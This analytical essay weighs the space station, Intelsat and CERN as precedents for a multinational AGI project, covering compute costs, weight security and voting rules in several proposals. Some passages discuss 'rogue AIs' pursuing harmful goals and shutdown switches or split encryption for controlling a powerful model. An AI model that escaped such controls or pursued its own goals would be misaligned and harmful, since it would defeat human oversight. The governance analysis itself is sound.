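China has never been a partner in the station. Harrison and Thomas trace much of the American mistrust to the lack of a clear division between China's civil and military space programmes. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American commercial satellite failed, and a US company passed on technical data that helped China improve its launchers. The data was also useful for long-range missiles, and the United States responded with strict controls. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China unless a law specifically authorised it.

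Military links alone do not explain China's exclusion, since the Soviet programme had them too. Harrison and Thomas argue that working with the Soviet Union taught the Americans a good deal about what it was doing, and that joint human spaceflight could do the same with China at little military risk. In 1993, Russia needed money and the United States wanted a particular concession on missiles in return. Washington probably had no comparable bargain to strike with China in 2011.

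The ISS project brought in Russia, a former rival, but left out China, which built its own station, Tiangong. In its 2026 plan, NASA argues for replacing the ISS promptly to avoid a gap in the American presence in orbit while the Chinese are "both inhabiting and rapidly maturing" their station.

### When the station will close

The official target for retiring the station is still 2030. Under the plan GAO describes, the station begins to descend in 2028, a special SpaceX vehicle docks with it in 2029, and that vehicle pushes it into the ocean at the end of 2030 or early in 2031. Europe, Japan and Canada accepted the 2030 date in 2022 and 2023, but Russia was committed only to 2028 until July 2026. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reported that Russia then agreed to stay through 2030 and worked out a joint programme with the United States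 for winding down flights late that year.

The date may move again. In October a Russian deputy prime minister said Moscow and its partners were discussing an extension to 2032. NASA replied in November that it was still aiming for 2030 but saw no technical obstacle to operating the station longer, according to *МКС могут использовать и после 2030 года* (2026). NASA plans to decide in 2027 whether to launch the deorbit vehicle on schedule or keep the station running. The partners designed the station to last 15 years, but NASA officials told GAO it could continue until the late 2030s or 2040 if necessary.

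The former rivals are planning separate successors to the station. NASA wants to buy services from commercial stations, while Russia intends to launch the first module of its own station in 2028, according to TASS's *ISS partners decide to extend station operations until 2030*. In July the heads of the two agencies discussed common technical standards for whatever each country builds next.

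## Where the comparison between AGI and the space station holds and where it fails

Supporters of a joint AGI project can cite four precedents from the space station. Former rivals shared sensitive technology, each partner came to depend on the others' equipment, the cost was high enough to be worth sharing, and the partnership survived political crises. Each has some counterpart in AI, but usually one too weak to support the comparison. The differences are larger, and several arise because owning a space station does not make a country powerful.

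### Sharing technology with a rival

The United States and Russia joined their space station programmes even though the rockets that launch stations are closely related to ballistic missiles. They did so by sharing little more than the data they needed to connect their modules safely.

Some AI work divides up in the same way. Two countries can compare methods for testing whether a model is dangerous without showing each other the model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that researchers in rival countries, including the United States and China, already cooperate on AI. It assesses four areas of safety research separately because the risks differ from one area to another.

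A joint AGI project would require its members to share much more knowledge than the space station did. They would work on a single system, and the engineers who trained it would learn most of what they needed to train another one at home. Rivals were able to cooperate on the station while keeping their secrets, so it is poor evidence that they would pool those secrets to build AGI.

### Depending on each other's parts

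Neither the United States nor Russia can run the space station alone. Countries depend on each other in a similar way for AI hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a supply chain in which a few organisations dominate the design of AI chips, the lithography machines and the manufacturing. No country makes the most advanced chips entirely by itself.

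But this dependence is strongest while a country is acquiring its chips. The station's partners need each other every day, whereas a country with a data centre and a finished model can run the model without anyone's help, at least until it wants newer hardware.

A coalition could deliberately make its members depend on each other every day, for instance by using chips that run large training jobs only if several governments approve. Sastry and colleagues discuss such controls but call them highly speculative, since nobody has shown that they would work or resist tampering. So the space station is a reasonable comparison for building AGI, but it is a reasonable comparison for using AGI only if someone can make these controls work and resist tampering.

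### Whether AGI costs enough to need pooled money

The space station, the physics laboratory CERN and the fusion experiment ITER all have high fixed costs, according to Sastry and colleagues, who expect the computing needed for advanced AI to be expensive enough to give countries the same reason to collaborate. Most countries do have that reason. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent, and argues that medium-sized economies would have to work together to build competitive models.

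The argument for sharing costs is much weaker for the United States. Meta alone expects to make capital investments of $135–145 billion in 2026, according to Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026). Designing and building the entire space station cost a little over $100 billion over decades. According to the US government's own auditors, bringing in Russia didn't save the Americans money either. Pooling resources helped the smaller partners get into orbit, but the United States had other reasons for inviting them.

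On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published figures that AI companies usually keep secret, which gave another reason to doubt that AGI needs pooled money. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. He credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders had generally assumed the company used far more computing power.

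As a rough estimate, suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, roughly one seven-hundredth of the cost of building the station. Many governments and companies could afford that alone.

Kaplan also shows that a bigger first stage of training does not always produce the better model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better after that stage than o3 did, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, against o3's 149. The difference came from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the evaluations behind the index did not all use the same settings, though the 12-point gap is nearly twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

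None of this makes it cheap to stay in front. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because the final training run is only one of the things it pays for. Researchers also have to test their ideas, and most ideas fail. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

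If a company doubles its labour, whether by hiring people or using AI, progress speeds up by only 46 percent. To double the pace, it must also double its computing power. These figures are based on exponents that one researcher assumed, though Tadepalli says his main conclusion does not depend on them.

Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical technique that makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and one of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A developer who learned the technique but could afford only small runs would gain little from it.

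Sharing the cost is a good reason for Canada or Japan to join a coalition, but not for the United States, which already has most of the computing power. Sastry and colleagues suggested that members of a joint project could build trust by raising their investments step by step, since the more each one puts in, the less likely it is to be hiding a project of similar size. This approach works only if a competitive project is too big to hide, so cheaper training undermines it.

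backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post written the day after Anthropic's disclosure, called the figures really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic was describing most of its released models, so its strongest ones may have needed more, and that what matters is how much computing power the dangerous abilities require. Nesov's reply is fair, but that amount falls as algorithms improve. Anthropic itself has recommended since June that regulation of large developers' models should start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the earlier threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

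### Lasting through a crisis

The station's partners kept working together after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That same year, Russia lost the observer status it had held at CERN since 1991. One likely reason for the difference is that NASA could not run the station without Russia, whereas CERN could run its machines without it. NASA's dependence on Russia seems to have protected the station partnership more than two decades of goodwill did.

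The space station's partners have a reason to stay together through a crisis, because each side would be left with only half a station if they split. An AGI project would have the same protection only if its members could not carry on separately. After a split, each side might still have a complete AGI system and a new reason to race the other.

### Power, and Istvan's objection

The station gives its partners laboratory time, experience and some prestige. None of them can use it to coerce another, which is partly why they could accept American leadership and why countries outside the partnership lost little. Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI could turn into a de facto world government if AI then improved quickly enough. A government deciding whether to join an AGI coalition would have to ask who could later overrule it and on what subjects.

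Part of the station's arrangement might still carry over. Its partners divide the use of the laboratory according to what they contribute, and members of an AGI project could divide time on the finished model in the same way. But they could not divide decisions about what goals to give the model or whether to build a more powerful one, because those decisions bind everyone.

Forethought treats the danger as a reason to prefer a coalition of democratic governments, with explicitly temporary rules, large benefits for countries outside it and credible assurances about their sovereignty. That is a sensible conclusion about who ought to build AGI, but the same danger would make this coalition harder to form than the space station's, because every clause about voting would matter far more.

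Istvan described this difference in Motherboard in 2015. He contrasted the "good old fashioned teamwork" on the space station with military power and the protection of families, where he concluded there was "much less room for cooperation". As evidence, he cited the spread of nuclear weapons, which countries had developed for themselves when they could have formed a consortium.

The best reply is that security can also be a reason to cooperate. Governments have long worked with rivals to manage the risks of advanced technologies, and the space station is an example. The United States brought Russia in largely because it was worried about missiles. If an uncontrollable AGI would harm Americans, Russians and Chinese alike, each has a selfish reason to help the others avoid building one.

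This answers Istvan's general claim better than his specific one. The missile deal limited what Russia could sell, but the two countries did not build missiles together. Nuclear rivals have likewise negotiated limits and inspections while keeping their weapons programmes separate. Given that record, rivals who share a danger could plausibly agree on rules and joint safety research. But Istvan doubted a consortium that would build the most powerful technology of all, and the station is not a counterexample to that doubt.

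### Joining after the race

Russia joined the space station only after the Moon race had ended and the Soviet Union had collapsed, so the station is not a precedent for cooperating instead of racing. The leading AI companies and countries are still closely matched, and none has collapsed as the Soviet Union did.

The timing also differs. Bostrom recommended an early agreement, but the United States and Russia made theirs late, when both knew who was stronger and what each needed from the other. That helps explain why the agreement succeeded, but it is harder to see how anyone could repeat it at the start of a contest.

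The United States and the Soviet Union did cooperate in space during the Cold War, but they only exchanged data and docked once in orbit. If those are the right precedents for a race in progress, they support modest projects such as shared safety tests or a channel for reporting accidents.

### Companies that are already ahead

No company was about to launch a space station first when Reagan ordered one in 1984, or when Russia joined the project nine years later. Companies worked on it as contractors and had few other customers for a station, so governments could take fifteen years over it without losing business to anyone.

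A joint AGI project would start behind several companies that have large incomes and plans of their own. Forethought, in its report on Intelsat, expects people to use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, not for science or war, so these companies would give up their main business if they left AGI to governments. The coalition would have to hire them, buy them, or restrain them by law. NASA never faced that choice with the space station, so the comparison fails for the start of the project, which matters most to anyone proposing one today.

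### Modules and model weights

Every module of the station has one owner and can be in only one place, so a country that left the partnership could not take a copy of the station with it.

The valuable part of an AI system is its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with access can copy them, and the owner may not notice. Sastry and colleagues contrast hardware, which is physical and hard to move in secret, with data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to share. Each country in a coalition could therefore own one of its data centres, much as the station's partners own their modules, but the countries could not divide ownership of the model that way.

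If every member receives the weights, any member can leave with a complete AGI or have it stolen. Sastry and colleagues consider sending weights to licensed organisations in each country and call the secure transfer "an extremely challenging problem". If the weights stay at one site and members use the model remotely, the host country could cut the others off or seize the system.

Companies already struggle with theft. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. A project with staff from several governments would have the same problem and more people with divided loyalties.

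### What a delay costs

The station's delays were expensive, but no rival station made it worthless in the meantime. The Zvezda module arrived more than two years late and was still as useful as it would have been on time.

In AI, two years is much longer than the gap between the leading countries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States. Dario Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects would overtake them. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that nobody Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer about how large a lead would be enough.

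Delay would probably reduce the American lead by less than simple subtraction suggests. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work, which they do partly by training on the outputs of American models. If American laboratories released their models later, Chinese ones would have less to learn from. A joint project that kept its work secret might slow its competitors in the same way. But it would still have to run on a schedule of months, whereas the station's partners took five years to launch the first module after inviting Russia.

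Bostrom wanted slower progress, so finishing AGI late would not in itself be a failure, but it would become one if someone outside the project finished first with fewer precautions.

### The power left outside

China was not a partner in the space station and built its own, which did not harm the partnership. But if a coalition left China out of an AGI project, China would have strong reason to continue alone, and the race would go on between two larger teams. *Global, selective, or both?* likewise argues that only a global agreement can prevent an arms race in AI weapons, because one country that starts to build them gives the others a reason to follow.

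A coalition of democracies would be more like Freedom, the station the United States planned with its allies to compete with the Soviet Union, than like today's space station.

China's absence from the space station was a political decision, however, and not every joint project leaves China out. The seven members of ITER, the fusion project, include the United States, China and Russia. On membership alone, ITER is a better precedent than the station, but fusion power has not yet given anyone an advantage worth fighting over.

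### Small teams and late projects

ITER, the international fusion project, is a less encouraging precedent for speed because it is unfinished and years behind schedule. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 28*, the software developer who objected to Bostrom's plan said it reminded him of an article about how hard the fusion project was to coordinate.

Some of his reasons were specific to software. He argued that a team needs fluent English speakers because the documentation for programmers' tools is mostly in English, and that Silicon Valley's best managers hire the most brilliant people they can find. A coalition would find it difficult to hire this way if each member expected a share of the jobs. He admitted that he did not feel very qualified to say how to write great software, and suggested looking at the research.

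The station supports his warning about time and money, but not a prediction of outright failure, because crews have lived there since 2000. The leading AI companies are also no longer small teams. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. But each company still has a single management that can settle arguments quickly. The objection therefore applies more to divided authority than to size.

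He also suggested a way around it, in which one core team in a single place would write all the software while outside teams followed the work closely enough to understand it and looked for flaws. To motivate the outside teams, he proposed giving whichever team found a bug the prestige of writing the correction. He had read that a company writing software for the space shuttle used a similar structure.

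An AGI project with one core team would be quite different from the station, where each partner manages its own hardware. Everyone would be checking the same system. The drawback is that the checkers would learn how to build AGI. The developer counted this as an advantage, but a government would worry if the checkers came from a rival country.

Outside checking has begun on a small scale, without a coalition. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks in 2026 and interviewed its staff. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks.

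Anthropic removed a good deal from the published version. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement. The company also plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside it, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

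This is encouraging evidence that outsiders can inspect a core team's work. But METR does not build competing models, and Anthropic invited it in. A rival government's inspectors would face much more suspicion and would probably find more pages deleted.

### Is AI a space race at all?

Some critics also reject the other half of the 2015 comparison. In *Beyond the Space Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a foreign policy institute in Washington, Max Scott points out that the space race had clear milestones such as reaching orbit and landing on the Moon. AI progress is continuous and spread among many developers, and nobody agrees on what would count as AGI. He also expects any advantage from being first to be short-lived. He was criticizing the US government's AI plan of July 2025, which had "Winning the AI Race" in its title.

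Other critics worry that the image encourages governments to treat another country's progress as their own loss, to regulate less for fear of falling behind, and to put advanced technology ahead of social problems. *AI Technologies and International Relations* describes similar objections to the phrase "AI arms race", including that it directs attention to the most powerful states and away from what countries could achieve together.

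Scott is right that AI has no agreed finish line, but the space race had none either until Kennedy chose the Moon. Governments could also choose a milestone for AI, though reaching it would probably not end the contest. The Moon landing settled a question of prestige, while a company or army with a better AI system can keep using and improving it.

Whether AI has a natural finish line depends on how fast it will improve, which is an older dispute. "Race" would be a fair description if Bostrom was right about a fast takeoff. If progress stays gradual, Scott's account is better, and it would not be obvious when a single joint project had finished its work.

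His own examples of collaboration are less convincing. He praises the internet and GPS as products of global cooperation, but acknowledges that both began as military projects. The United States developed them first and other countries joined later, so they are better precedents for a national project that shares its results than for a coalition that builds something together.

### What would make the station a good guide

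For the station to be a good model for AGI, several things would have to be true that are not true now:

- The leading companies would work for the project, or under limits as strict as its own.
- The United States and China would both belong to it, or the one outside would be too far behind to overtake a project that ran years late.
- No member could run the finished system without the others, or leave with a working copy.
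- Members could detect a secret rival project even as better algorithms made one cheaper to run.
- The members would trust the rules for making decisions enough to keep to them after the system had become powerful.

The first two would give the project at least a short monopoly on developing AGI, which Forethought wants so that the project could pause for a few months when it needed to. The third would help keep any one country from controlling superintelligence. Forethought ranks political feasibility above both goals.

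The space station partnership became feasible in 1993 when the United States gave Russia money in exchange for restraint over missile technology. A similar deal over AGI would require each government to want something it could not get by winning the race. The most likely candidate is protection from a system that neither could control, but this prospect would persuade only governments that believe such a system is possible.

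## Designs for a joint project

The best current argument for a joint project is that it would give more control over how AI is developed, since the United States does not need its partners' money. A developer with no close rival could make the short pauses that Forethought wants. It could also hold back the most dangerous uses of AI, bring forward helpful ones and concentrate its security effort on one set of model weights. Competing companies risk falling behind if they do these things.

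A single government could obtain such a monopoly, but there is a reason to share it: whoever controls the first superintelligence may be able to ignore everyone else. Bengio (2023) points out in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that if a single democratic country controlled the most advanced AI and then lost its democracy, all of humanity could be in danger. Partners with real votes would reduce that danger, and they would probably also insist on a formal agreement to share the benefits.

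Governments could also protect the model's weights better than companies can. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing them.

For a joint project to work, it must have no serious rival, and its partners must be able to restrain its strongest member. These requirements conflict because the United States, which could do the most to secure the project's monopoly, has the least reason to accept restraint.

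### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban everywhere else

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the most complete monopoly. One institution would develop advanced AI for the whole world, and the countries that signed its treaty would forbid anyone else to do so. The proposed ban would cover training runs of more than 10^24 operations outside the institution. Cloud computing companies would enforce it, since they already track the size of the jobs they run. In the longer term, members would keep a register of AI chips and deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that did not join.

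Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit on training compute has to fall as algorithms improve. The limit was easier to rely on in 2023 than it is now that Anthropic has disclosed how much capability it gets from modest training runs. At some point, a dangerous run would be too small for a cloud company to notice.

MAGIC's researchers would start with systems about as capable as the best that already exist, rather than try to build the most powerful AI as soon as possible. They would look for designs whose limits they could prove, and move on to more capable systems only after succeeding. Otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. There was little evidence at the time that such designs would work. The research also carries a risk, because a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller system would make the largest systems stronger if it leaked.

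The laboratory would have no internet connection, and its staff would undergo strict background checks and work in separate compartments. Singapore is one suggested site because it has good relations with both the United States and China. Every country could join the ban, but few people would see the most sensitive research. Members would share the results, starting with narrow scientific tools, such as medical ones, which cost almost nothing to copy.

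This is a sensible way to combine wide membership with secrecy, but most members would have to trust a laboratory they could not inspect closely, and the proposal has no voting rule that might reassure them. Hausenloy and colleagues also don't address political feasibility, except to suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans and build a treaty on them. MAGIC is therefore more useful for understanding what a full monopoly would involve than for working out how to get one.

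### Shared access and shared safety research

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), describes four kinds of international body. One would assess the science and another would set standards. The other two, a Frontier AI Collaborative and an AI Safety Project, would do technical work.

The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or develops advanced AI and makes it available to countries the market serves badly. The closest model is Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries. More speculatively, countries might have to accept strict AI rules to get access, and a neutral coalition with strong technology could reduce the fear of falling behind in an AI race.

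Ho and colleagues doubt that a Collaborative would be a good way to share AI's benefits or to steady relations between states. Many countries lack the infrastructure and training to benefit from AI even with access to it, so the money might do more good in other kinds of development aid. A system powerful enough to steady relations between states would also be dangerous to spread, and they leave open whether a Collaborative could provide that stability without spreading dangerous technology.

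The AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and give them large computers and access to companies' models, so they could work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. It would publish its safety findings and could license its other inventions cheaply to members. Membership might start with risk-conscious governments, such as those of the US and UK, and broaden later.

A joint project could draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed, so Ho and colleagues suggest letting them hold posts at both. Companies might also refuse the project access to their models for fear that someone would copy them. Ho and colleagues point out that some tests need only an ordinary customer's access, and that studies of a model's inner workings need its weights but can often use an older model.

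The AI Safety Project looks like the easiest of these bodies to start, because no company would have to stop work. For the same reason, it would do little about the race. Better safety methods help only if the companies use them. Even then, if companies use part of any safety gain to go faster, as in Gan's model, the benefit would be smaller than it looks.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio wants laboratories in several democracies to work on AI that could defend people against "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. The laboratories would be independent non-profits with mostly public funding. An umbrella body would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool some of their computing power. The laboratories would share discoveries with one another but keep the sensitive ones from everyone else.

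He rejects companies for this job because investors would press them to expand and to keep discoveries to themselves. He also distrusts money from any single government because it might come with military or economic aims. The member countries would therefore negotiate the funding together and forbid the laboratories to seek dominance for anyone.

Bengio's network differs from MAGIC mainly in what would happen if a laboratory lost control of its AI. MAGIC has only one laboratory, so nobody else would have a comparable system. In Bengio's network, the rogue AI would face several well-behaved systems of at least equal ability. This is an advantage if defence is about as easy as attack, but much less of one if a single system can do irreversible damage before the others respond, for instance with a biological weapon. Laboratories that share their methods may also all make the same mistake.

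In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio later extended the idea to AGI itself, proposing non-profit laboratories in different countries under multilateral control. He adds that nobody yet has a reliable way to check whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty. A network of laboratories can start without such checks, but it cannot do much about a secret project outside it.

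### "CERN for AI"

The physics laboratory CERN is the most popular model for a joint project. Its members pooled money and expertise to build machines on a scale that Chatham House says no single country could have reached alone. According to *AI Relevant Regulation CERN*, each of the 23 member states sends two delegates to the governing council, one for its government and one for its scientists. Associate members pay less and have limited votes, and the United States is only an observer.

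RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found no consistent view of the form, function or purpose of a "CERN for AI", and sorted the proposals into five concepts. It assessed their potential value using Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that considers an organisation's existing rivals, possible new entrants, substitutes for its product, and the bargaining power of its suppliers and customers.

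Porter's five forces framework helps distinguish the proposals. A public laboratory that trained general-purpose models would face rivals with far bigger budgets, free substitutes (models with downloadable weights), and a handful of powerful chip suppliers. One that did only safety research would have fewer rivals, but it would depend on AI companies for its main input, access to their models. However, Porter devised the framework for businesses, and a laboratory with a weak market position could still be worth its cost to the public if it prevented one serious accident.

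The most detailed European proposal, from the International Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has a budget of €35 billion over three years. That is about €12 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what Meta alone expects to invest in 2026. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, estimate that the project would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, on no more than five sites, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Members would receive dividends from the models the project sold. The centre's *Building CERN for AI* leaves final control with the member countries, at first those of the European Union and European Economic Area plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

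In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage imagines something closer to a full joint project, with many countries and companies pooling their resources in one civilian effort, possibly at several sites. He compares AI development today to a world where one person must put up each building alone, because the law or mutual distrust prevents collaboration, while respected architects warn that a mistake could kill everyone. The comparison makes pooling look obviously right, but it leaves out the developers' hope of beating one another. Brundage says he is not totally sure that a joint project is the right overall plan.

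*A CERN for AI is a distraction* calls instead for an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and would consider joint development only as part of a credible package that included a pause. It argues that the technical details need not be settled first, since the European Union passed its AI Act before every threshold had been defined.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which Bengio co-wrote, proposes a joint project among "bridge powers" that would not require the United States or China to join. It argues that these countries face a choice between depending on foreign AI, which its owners could restrict or use to collect data, and falling behind by using less AI. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff in return for licences and guaranteed access. Appointed managers would make most decisions under the members' supervision.

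The *Blueprint* projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. A group of rich countries could afford that, but it is less clear that they could recruit the researchers. According to the *Blueprint*, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who left those countries decades ago and may not want to return.

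None of the CERN-like projects would have a monopoly. If one succeeded, it would give more countries a say over advanced AI, but it would also add another competitor to the race.

### What Intelsat was

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a closer precedent than the space station in that a company was ahead when governments stepped in. AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, told regulators in 1960 that it planned its own satellite system. According to Forethought, the US government expected that system to serve only rich countries. It wanted one that would also reach the developing world, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence.

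In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries on a global satellite communications system. Telephone and telegraph carriers held half its shares and the public held the rest. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement that set up Intelsat. COMSAT managed it and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first was launched in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

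The US government had leverage over AT&T that it does not have over AI companies, because it owned every rocket that could launch a satellite. Private companies own almost all the chips that train AI, so the government would have to use the law or money to get the same result.

Votes in Intelsat depended on how much each member was likely to use the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes and had a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent.

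Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days on a budget, contract or launch, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply without Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

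The Europeans accepted American control because they could not yet build a rival system and the interim agreement provided for a renegotiation. Talks began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. The new terms capped the American vote at 40 percent, moved management away from COMSAT over the following six years and made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

Those regional systems, and later fibre-optic cables, took much of Intelsat's business. Competition in rich countries forced it to cut prices, and its rules against price discrimination required it to charge poor countries the same low prices. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to pay for influence through satellites. Rich members stopped supporting the organisation, and in 2001 it became a private company.

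Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology when it wants other countries' goodwill. It is weaker evidence about a technology of great military importance, because the armed forces built separate satellites for secret communications, whereas an AGI project could not easily leave its military uses to someone else.

### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill has adapted this model for AGI in a note for Forethought that includes a draft treaty. Nine countries would found the project. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they supply essential parts of the chip industry.

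He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later, although Taiwan's TSMC makes chips that nobody else can currently replace. The founders alone therefore could not guarantee the project's hardware supply. Any other government could buy a stake, and large companies could buy stakes without votes.

The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally and half in proportion to population. The project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to pay for successive training runs.

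To be in good standing, a country would have to refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from attacking members. It would then receive a share of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that members would not use AI against its sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all trade related to AI.

The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise carry out. This would bring AGI forward. MacAskill would accept that in return for a lead big enough to let the project stop and start development, whereas Bostrom hopes collaboration would slow development down. If the project spent the extra money but failed to achieve a monopoly, it would have made the race faster.

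Members would need permission to train any model outside the project with more than 10^27 operations, and inspectors would check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. According to a companion note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a project that restricts only the most dangerous abilities meets less resistance because it can leave companies free to develop useful ones, such as forecasting. Forethought is unsure whether developers can separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones.

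The limit already looks too high. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth of that amount, so the treaty would have let companies keep building some of the most capable models outside the project. MacAskill allows the project to change the limit as algorithms improve, but it would have to lower it almost immediately.

Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

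### A vote under these shares

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give a model or whether to release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

Suppose the United States wants to release a model's weights. Assume that the other eight founders hold equal stakes of 1.875 percent, that governments have bought all the shares on sale, and that every country's shares carry votes. Five founders side with the United States. Six of nine founders is exactly two-thirds, so the proposal passes that test. But its votes come to

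52 + (5 × 1.875) = 61.4 percent

which is 5.3 points short. The supporters must win over some of the countries that bought shares or hold them through good standing. If all nine founders agreed, they would have 67 percent and could just manage without anyone else.

Now suppose that none of the other founders agrees, but non-founding countries with 15 percent of the votes do. The proposal has 67 percent of the votes but the support of only one of the nine founders, so it fails. However, the draft treaty at the end of the same note mentions only the share of votes. Under that wording the proposal would pass, and the United States could overrule all its closest partners together.

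A more serious gap concerns shares without votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent on offer and the project counted only the shares that carry votes, 77 points would remain. The American share would then be

52 / 77 = 67.5 percent

which is more than two-thirds. Only the requirement for founders' consent would still restrain the United States, and the draft treaty omits it. Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring a fixed number of votes in addition to the American ones. A new treaty could copy that rule.

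### Why countries might join

MacAskill argues that the United States would give up little and gain a monopoly that it would mostly control. Partners would share the cost and supply talented people, some of whom might refuse to work for a purely American project. The chip-making countries could also promise to supply American developers first.

Those countries could apply pressure as well. For example, the most advanced chip factories need machines made by the Dutch company ASML, and the Netherlands could threaten to withhold them or to supply China instead. MacAskill therefore suggests that a group of democracies agree on a position before approaching Washington, as the Europeans did in the Intelsat talks. He concedes that many such threats seem unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close.

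For countries other than the United States, the reason to join is fear of having no influence at all. If the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, they are better off with even a small vote on the most important questions.

The strength of these reasons depends on what American leaders believe. If they see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, the main attraction is sharing costs, which is a modest benefit for a country this rich. If they expect AI to improve itself rapidly, both the promises and the threats matter much more. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely in the second case, but that the first case is more likely to occur.

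He compares the plan with three alternatives. An American government project would be quicker to run and easier to keep secret, but would do less to prevent a dictatorship. Regulated private companies would spread power more widely and probably innovate more, but would leave the race going. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but would be harder to set up and could get stuck in the Security Council.

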